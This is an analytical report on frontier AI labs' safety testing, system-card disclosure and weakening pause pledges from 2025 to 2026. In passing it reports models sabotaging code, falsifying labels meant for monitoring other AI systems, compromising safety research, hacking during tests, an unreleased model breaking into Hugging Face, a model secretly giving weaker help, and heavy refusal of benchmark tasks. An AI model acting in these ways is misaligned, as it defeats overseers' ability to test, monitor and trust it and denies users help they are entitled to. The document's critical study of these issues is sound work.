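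Cross-testing remained popular. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). He didn't announce another round of mutual tests.

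One-sided testing, however, has grown. In October 2025 researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, published a comparison of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They used more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles, and found that even models from the same company often responded very differently. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) published simulations of models from six developers, including xAI and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It described cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems.

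Anthropic also publicly released Petri, the auditing tool that xAI adapted for Grok 4.20. Labs can use the same tool without giving each other access to their models, which is easier to arrange and avoids most of the legal trouble. But a lab that tests a rival's model without the rival's help can't relax its safeguards, and may end up measuring only refusals, as SpaceXAI first did with Claude Opus 4.8. Government institutes can sometimes get that access from several labs at once. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting on hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

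## What outside readers found in the safety reports, 2025 to 2026

Few people can test a frontier model with its safeguards relaxed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025. Almost everyone else has to rely on the system card, and even a long and frank card can leave readers unable to check its conclusions. From 2025, several outside groups began grading these documents, mainly on whether readers could check the labs' claims.

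### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Some of the team worked at the testing organisations METR and SecureBio.

The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming or trials with human volunteers. The criteria fall into six groups.

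| Group | Examples of what a lab should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test relates to, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test design and grading | The number of questions, their format, who wrote the answer key, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing time the model had |
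| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test, how many took it, and their qualifications |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

A lab partly meets a criterion if it gives a minimum of information and fully meets it if it gives more. For elicitation, for example, the minimum is a list of methods. To fully meet the criterion, the lab must also describe the methods in detail, including the limits on computing time and, if possible, some of the prompts.

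McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer for most criteria. In the one on thresholds, an imaginary lab and an outside body agree before the test that a score below 60%, the undergraduate score, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has these skills, and the lab would have to test further. Treating the two results differently is sensible, because a model that fails an easy exam probably can't do the harder job in a laboratory, but passing the exam proves much less.

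A high STREAM score doesn't mean a model is safe. A lab could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks, and readers would then have enough information to see that the test was poor.

### What zero failures in 100 attempts means

If a lab reports that a model produced no harmful outcomes in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. A model with a 3% chance of a harmful outcome on each attempt would complete all 100 without one about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). By the usual statistical convention, 100 clean attempts are therefore just enough for the lab to rule out rates above 3%, but not lower ones.

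After a perfect score on n attempts, the highest failure rate p consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless n is very small, p is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all clean | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a 3% failure rate is high if an attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. In its 2025 exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI ran each of 13 scheming scenarios 100 times per model, so a model that never failed in a scenario could still have a true failure rate of about 3% there.

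The lab therefore has to report the sample size and how many of the attempts used different questions. If testers ask ten questions ten times each, they learn much less than from asking 100 different questions, because a model that handles a question safely once will probably do so again.

Readers need to know about elicitation for a similar reason. If the lab was testing what the model can do and the model refused 60 of the 100 requests, only the other 40 attempts provide evidence of its ability, and the limit rises to about 7.5%. The calculation also holds only for the methods the testers used. If they typed plain requests, a clean result is little evidence of how the model would respond to someone who spends a week looking for a jailbreak.

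Whether 100 attempts were enough depends on the lab's threshold, the highest failure rate it can tolerate. A lab that can tolerate a 5% failure rate needs about 60 attempts without a failure to show that its model is below that level, while a lab that can tolerate only 0.1% needs about 3,000. A reader who doesn't know the threshold can calculate the upper limit on the failure rate but can't judge whether it was low enough.

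### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a June 2025 version of the Gemini card. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Some other companies had published too little about their tests for a useful comparison.

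Of the 23 criteria in the results, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven. The documentation for any single test met fewer criteria, because each lab left out details that another included. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

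All three labs left out sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of which results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI does set "indicative thresholds" in advance, but neither explained how a mix of high and low scores would lead to a different risk rating.

The omissions could change readers' impression of a model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the virology test.

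OpenAI's card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which a model has to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version probably hid real progress in a dangerous field. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's advice to use the harder version, since SecureBio published it after the o3 card came out, but OpenAI could have explained how the format might affect the result.

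Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Each question was also worth about three percentage points of the score.

Reed and his co-authors marked the labs' reports against STREAM, a checklist they had all helped write and that didn't exist when the labs wrote the reports. They gave reasons for each mark and showed drafts to the companies, which reduces the risk of plain mistakes but doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

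### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers far more than test reports. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

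| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The table is probably right, because the institute seems to round down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, though on its scale a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− is worth 2.7. Either way, a gap of 0.02 points means very little when seven people give letter grades without fixed weights.

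The findings on testing are more useful than the grades. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for the flagship model the institute examined. Such a trial measures how much better people do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, with the model's help. Anthropic had run uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but did not run them for Opus 4.7. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with novices and several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google used preliminary results from it to assess a later Gemini model. Relying on an older model's results is reasonable if the new model is only slightly better, but it becomes harder to justify with every release.

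The institute also found almost no independent review of the labs' own tests. Outside testers usually run their own tests rather than check the lab's work. A reviewer would look at the lab's raw results, try to repeat some of them and say whether the conclusions follow. The evidence sheets list no such review for any of the nine flagship models.

Several labs gave outsiders access to models before release. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security company Irregular and the British and American government institutes early access to GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and OpenAI offers to, though some decline. Both companies say the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

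The labs' control over publication seems a bigger problem than their paying for the tests. Companies in other industries pay their auditors too, and payment alone doesn't make a test worthless. OpenAI and Google each make the final decision about what their own cards include on outside tests. Outsiders need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from its pre-release period, although they can test the released model and publish those results freely. The longest continuous access either company gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks.

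Outside testing can also come too late to protect a lab from risks in its own use of a model. OpenAI told the institute that external tests finished after a period of broad use by its own staff. In its text, the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the order of external testing and broad internal use, but its evidence sheet records that Meta's external tests finished before broad internal use.

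Most of the index is based on public documents and answers to the institute's survey, which only five of the nine companies returned. The institute acknowledges it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful, so a lab that exaggerates can score well.

The evidence also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting it on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released a more capable model. Its sheets on xAI's testing describe the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, although xAI had published a much fuller card for Grok 4.20 in April.

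The institute is also not a neutral party, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. One of the reviewers leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The panel's views may well have affected its harsher judgements, such as those on the labs' retreat from pledges to pause. Those views matter less for the findings on testing, because anyone can check whether a system card reports an uplift trial.

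A different method can produce a very different ranking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to search public documents and vote on whether each company covered each topic on a list in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, level with Anthropic, while the institute's panel gave xAI an F. The Atlas measures whether a company has written about a topic, and a company can write a detailed paragraph about deception that readers have no way to check.

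### The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and hacking. A few vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The system card was 319 pages long, according to the technology site Noqta.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers studied the documents and didn't test the models. They report that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer.

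Outsiders also had trouble running their own tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the tasks. It treated science questions as risky and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through, so the testers had to separate the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those it shared. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its official test because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the test's secret questions.

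Simula also thought Anthropic had presented the model as safer than the evidence suggested. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula said the model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic had reported all this in the card, but Simula argued that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline.

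This criticism is partly right. Anthropic says in the summary at the front of its *System Card* (2026) that the model's responses on suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that changes to the instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website largely dealt with the problem. Those changes don't necessarily help people who reach the model through another company's product.

On prompt injection, the summary reports the best result any model had achieved on an outside benchmark, and scores between those of two earlier Claude models on tests of coding and computer use. A model can improve on one attack and get worse on another, so Simula and Anthropic may both be right. But the summary omits the sevenfold increase in compromised safety research, which is probably the finding a worried reader would most want to see. Simula's published summary gives the ratio without the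 underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

The most controversial part of the card described a safeguard under which Fable 5 could deliberately give weaker help, without telling the user, when asked for help with building frontier language models. The restrictions on biology and hacking instead passed the request to a less capable model and notified the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, while Noqta put the figure at 0.05%.

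Anthropic's reason for the restriction was that Fable 5 could speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards. The concern is real, but hiding the restriction was a poor way to address it. As *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, an AI researcher could never know whether an answer reflected the model's full ability. An outsider testing how well the model could do AI research might likewise have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

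Anthropic admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, Noqta reported. On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard and revised the card. Requests of this kind in Claude's apps would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see which model had answered. Anthropic listed the change at the front of the revised card.

The card worked as intended in this case. Anthropic disclosed something unpopular, outsiders read it and objected, and the company changed the product within two days. Reuel and colleagues recommend that a report tell readers where to find the current authoritative version, and a changelog also helps with that.

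Simula found similar weaknesses at OpenAI and Google, whose cards also contained results that outsiders couldn't reproduce. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety. The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 as "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, with no evidence of severe problems. Simula criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details of contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. But it found that Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with others.

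### Agents with no report of their own

System cards usually describe a model, but many people now use agents, products that let a model carry out tasks such as filling in forms or writing and running code. The AI Agent Index, led by researchers at the University of Cambridge, used information available up to the end of 2025 to examine 30 prominent agents. The university's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the results.

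Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, all of them from frontier labs: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23, though some may have run tests without publishing the results. Browser agents, which can click and type on websites for the user, had the largest gaps, with 64% of the safety information missing, compared with 43% for chat agents.

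Almost all the agents made outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers might argue that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has already done the testing. That argument is fair for dangerous knowledge, since an agent's developer probably can't teach the model much about pathogens, but weak for prompt injection, because the damage a malicious web page can do depends on whether the developer lets the agent read the user's email or spend their money. Yet the index found documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities for only two of the 30 agents. Leon Staufer, who led the study, said that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from the model.

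### Misuse, trade secrets and cost

The best reason to withhold detail is that it could help an attacker. A full sample question about enhancing a virus might be dangerous, and a description of how testers got past the safeguards would show others how to do the same. Anthropic promises to publish key information about its tests but excludes "sensitive details".

This doesn't justify most of the gaps, because nobody can make a weapon from the number of questions in a test, the margin of error or the average score of human experts. For dangerous material, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the lab black out parts of a sample question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. The lab could also show the full details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then confirm in the report that the lab's methods were sound. STREAM gives the lab credit for doing this. But external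 review requires independent reviewers with time and access, and the Future of Life Institute found hardly any.

Labs also worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. This is a good reason to keep most of a question set private, but publishing one example would do little harm.

Trade secrets are a plausible reason for withholding some details of elicitation, because the tools and prompts that get the best out of a model in a test can also make it a better product. But Reed and colleagues found that labs differed in what they left out. Google published confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A lab would probably lose little by publishing a type of information that a competitor already publishes.

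Mamirov and colleagues note that thorough documentation also costs money, because it takes dedicated staff, and that companies in a hurry treat it as secondary to the product. But reporting basic details about a test should take little extra work, because the lab already knows how many questions the test contained and how many times it ran them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences.

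Uplift trials take time and work, which is a much better reason for not running one for every model. Researchers have to recruit volunteers, supervise them and wait for them to finish, and a lab may have released another model by then. A lab could reasonably run a trial for one model and rely on it for the next few, provided it explained how much more capable the newer models were and how large an improvement would require a new trial.

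## Safety pledges become conditional on rivals, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised the safety frameworks behind their system cards. The early frameworks dealt mostly with a lab's own models, but several revisions also take into account how careful rival labs are.

All four labs promised in Seoul to stop if they could not keep a model's risk below their thresholds, and that promise has no exception for a lab whose rivals are careless.

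### OpenAI's clause

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires safeguards before the release of a model with dangerous abilities. But OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that critics objected within a day.

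To use the clause, OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released such a model, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

These conditions are fairly strict as written, but two of them get easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. If a rival already sells a model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so OpenAI could argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI would also need very few safeguards to be more protective than that rival.

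OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would have to announce a decision that depended on this risk. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, a power the Future of Life Institute wants it to give up.

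OpenAI's strongest remaining promise covers models at "Critical", the highest level in its framework. These models need safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, the predecessor of the model it held back in September, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited Astra's abilities and a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts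 AI models. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and linked to the framework of April 2025.

OpenAI let some Astra training continue in August under tighter security. It kept its promise to halt only if the security rules it wrote that summer count as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI can reasonably say they do, but it wrote at least some of them after it had the model, and nobody outside the company had to agree that they were good enough.

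OpenAI published more rules on 18 November, covering research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company now trains models in an environment with no internet connection and can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic's change went further. Until February 2026, it had a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original pledge as a promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

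Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists can differ a lot. If a model could help a well-funded team of experts create a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks any developer should make a strong argument that even attackers of this kind couldn't reliably jailbreak it or steal it. That would probably need security around the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat.

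An appendix lists the cases in which rivals' conduct would still oblige Anthropic to act. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

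OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its rivals are careful. When the evidence is unclear, therefore, only OpenAI's requirement applies. Anthropic writes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

### Anthropic's reasons

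Anthropic called the difficulty a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

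The announcement of version 3.0 adds more practical reasons. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and governments, but it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

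Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Finally, the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected the idea because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is to its credit, since outsiders can notice an openly withdrawn promise more easily than a test that a lab has quietly made easy for itself.

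But the practical reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write better thresholds, or to treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold, as Anthropic says it had been doing. Only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic would go ahead with a model it knew was too dangerous by its own standard. Anthropic's public explanations also relied on that argument. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes the company citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

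Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the revision broke none of its own rules. Still, a pledge to pause has little value unless the company keeps it when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels at which pausing was most likely to be expensive.

### What Anthropic still has to do

Most of Anthropic's remaining duties are to explain itself. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models, plus any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In the report, it must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of other companies' models.

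If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve a Risk Report, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it as well.

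Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an independent researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers would then see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. In February, none of its models met the test for compulsory review. Anthropic will also pay for a yearly outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the check will not cover whether its decisions were good. Anthropic describes its published goals for improving safeguards as "not hard commitments".

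Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In version 3.1, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. In version 3.2, it let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which is an improvement because the people whose work is under review no longer have the only say.

Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model until January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company still paused after giving up the pledge, but nobody could have held it to this delay or can require another.

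### Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by adding conditions about competitors.

Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. In its 2024 framework it promised a response plan, not a pause, if a model came close to a threshold. Its firmest promise to stop was the one Google signed in Seoul. The institute credited the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but urged it to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The institute also found it unclear whether anyone below the company's top executives could halt a deployment.

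The evidence for the charge against Meta is weaker. The institute's main recommendations to Meta concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits, and don't mention pausing. The institute also credited Meta for provisions on loss of control, which the version METR compared in 2025 did not cover.

### Does a competitor clause help the careless?

The best argument for these clauses is that a careful lab that pauses alone would lose a great deal and protect almost nobody. Suppose it pauses for a year because it can't make its next model safe, while a careless rival a few months behind carries on. The rival then releases the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards. Customers and staff move to the rival, leaving the careful lab with less money for safety research and less influence over governments. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had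 both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

This argument is strong if the rival is both close behind and careless. It is much weaker if the lab has a long lead, as Anthropic acknowledges in its appendix, or if the nearest rivals are about as careful as it is. In February 2026, Anthropic's closest competitors had frameworks much like its own. The argument also depends on nobody reacting to a pause. If a leading lab stopped work and said its model was too dangerous, governments and the public might take the danger far more seriously, and rivals would have to explain why they were continuing.

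The institute's reviewers called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that several of the reviewers already had strong concerns about advanced AI, but their objection doesn't depend on those concerns. A competitor clause, which lets a lab relax its safety commitments if a rival releases a dangerous model, rewards the least careful lab, because that lab no longer looks unusually reckless once the others have relaxed theirs. Anthropic feared that the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace if it paused, but under a competitor clause those developers can also help set the safety standard.

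### An illustration with two labs

An invented example shows how a competitor clause can change what labs do. Two labs each have a model that needs more safety work, and each must choose to wait or release now. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both release, each gets 2.

Releasing gets each lab 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other releases. So both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the real companies.

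If customers, recruits and the press punish any lab that releases early, and the penalty is greater than 1, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The table uses a penalty of 1.5. In its last column, the public excuses a lab if its rival has released early too, which is roughly what labs ask for when they adopt a competitor clause.

| One lab's choice and its rival's | No penalty | Penalty for any release | Penalty waived if the rival releases |
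|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, rival waits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Releases, rival waits | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Waits, rival releases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Releases, rival releases | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

With the waiver, a lab still prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait (3 against 2.5). But if it expects the rival to release, it prefers to release too (2 against 1). The labs could now end up in either of two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both release.

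Which one they reach depends on how much each lab trusts its rival to wait. If a lab thinks its rival will wait with probability *q*, its average payoff is 1 + 2*q* for waiting and 2 + 0.5*q* for releasing, so waiting is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. For a penalty of size *p*, *q* must be above 1/*p*, so with a penalty of 1.1 the lab would have to be about 91% sure that its rival will wait.

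The order of events matters too. If people excuse only the lab that releases second, neither lab wants to go first, because the first ends up with 0.5 once its rival follows. OpenAI's clause is closer to this safer version, because it applies only after a rival's release, which OpenAI has to confirm. Anthropic's policy relies partly on forecasts of what competitors "will soon develop", so two labs that each expect the other to go ahead can both feel excused.

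The example's payoffs count only the effects on the labs, although most of the possible harm falls on other people. Real labs are unequal, compete again with every new model, and can release with partial safeguards rather than all or none. There are also more than two labs, and one that doesn't care about its reputation would release first and give the others an excuse. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how a waiver could do damage, but not how likely that is.

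### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

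Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would score 54%, so closing much of the shortfall doesn't depend on unsolved science. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%.

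Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and often relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". Their plans for loss of control mostly described open research. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

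The researchers found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing. If a company never states how much risk it will accept, outsiders have trouble telling whether it has lowered its standard because of a rival or never had a firm one.

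The scoring criteria follow a scheme that a member of the research team helped propose, and the researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a company had made each commitment, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Anthropic ranked first based on the version of its policy that still included the pause pledge.

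### Calls for a pause, with conditions

As the labs weakened their individual promises to stop, they began to say they might stop together. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause.

The Future of Life Institute found all these statements heavily conditional. A pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

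Some of these conditions make sense. In the two-lab example, a lab facing a waiver waits only if it is fairly sure its rival will wait too, and verification could give it that confidence. But a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a pause on these terms, because they are so unlikely to be met soon and because, without a trigger, nobody could say it had broken its word.

The Hugging Face break-in made the discussion more urgent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September he hinted at a joint safety plan among the companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Any such plan would have to comply with antitrust law.

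In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wanted to slow development instead, in three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, democratic governments and industry jointly governing the pace, and coordination with China while the United States kept its export controls. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, the only one a single company could carry out.

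OpenAI published its answer hours later, on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as confidence in safety methods grew. Companies would have to show that their safeguards matched each new level of capability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, but did not explain how anyone would enforce the limit.

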